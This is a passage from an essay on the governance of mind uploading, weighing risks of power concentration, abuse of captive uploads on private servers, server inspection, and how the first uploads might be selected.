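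This works only if no upload gets too far ahead of the others. Salamon cites the nuclear arms race, in which the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival. For uploads running at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would amount to 4,000 subjective years, which she hopes they would spend designing careful safety measures for AI, but a dictator's upload would have just as long to pursue the dictator's aims.

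Another commenter was more worried about uploads with no power. People could run private servers full of captive uploads and do whatever they liked to them without anyone knowing. The commenter didn't expect governments to keep protecting the captives, because democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up, and uploads on a private server couldn't. Over time, the commenter argued, the law would come to suit those who could influence it. Wyeth replied that nobody can predict a world of uploads in such detail, and that people would put an enormous amount of thought into a plan if uploading became practical. He hoped to be among the first uploads so that he could help shape the rules. The commenter answered that big differences in power had led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would allow bigger ones than ever.

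The commenter has the stronger argument. It depends only on the levers existing and on some people enjoying power over others, so it holds even though nobody can foresee the details. Wyeth's hope doesn't help the captives either, because an upload on a stolen server is controlled by someone who isn't its original and whom it can't restrain.

Protecting uploads would depend partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing emulation openly would be safer if people can keep computers secure, but could be more dangerous if computers are bound to be insecure. They tentatively favour openness. Even a secure computer wouldn't protect an upload from the computer's owner, so somebody would have to inspect private machines. Shulman's inspectors, restored to an earlier state after each visit, could do this without learning everybody's secrets. But whoever chose the inspectors'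 saved state would have access to every server in the country.

### Whom to upload first

If the first uploads will have so much influence, it matters who they are. *Uploading Brain into Computer* compares the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. It recommends volunteers between 21 and 65 who are kind, content and not very interested in power, and excludes people with certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see what they were like when they weren't trying to impress anyone. Members of the research team and their relatives couldn't apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The paper also favors uploading several AI safety researchers at once, in case one went wrong.

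Uploading several people is sensible, but the screening has a serious gap, because the researchers would be watching people who had never had much power and wouldn't learn how they behaved when nobody could stop them. Wei Dai, who also replied to Wyeth, finds even carefully selected uploads much scarier than the plan he prefers, a long pause in AI development, partly because power corrupts. The researchers could run an upload in a simulated world that it seemed to rule to see what it did, but they would have to deceive it and probably erase the experience afterwards, as Emma's makers did.

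People would also disagree about who was suitable. Wyeth suggested choosing the first uploads partly for their philosophical ability. Dai replied that this would produce far too many atheists, and that many people would object to candidates who didn't represent them. He also asked why the first group, once it had power, would upload anybody else. Wyeth admitted he couldn't guarantee that it would. He said that if he were in the first group, he would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists next, meaning people from the online community where he was writing. This would not reassure people outside that community.

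A company looking for cheap workers and a committee worried about the future of humanity might choose similar people to upload, even though their criteria would differ. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends that the first person be fairly passive and dislike conflict, and Caplan expects owners to look for docile workers who don't complain. Such a person is unlikely to seize power, but also unlikely to stand up to an owner who abuses it.
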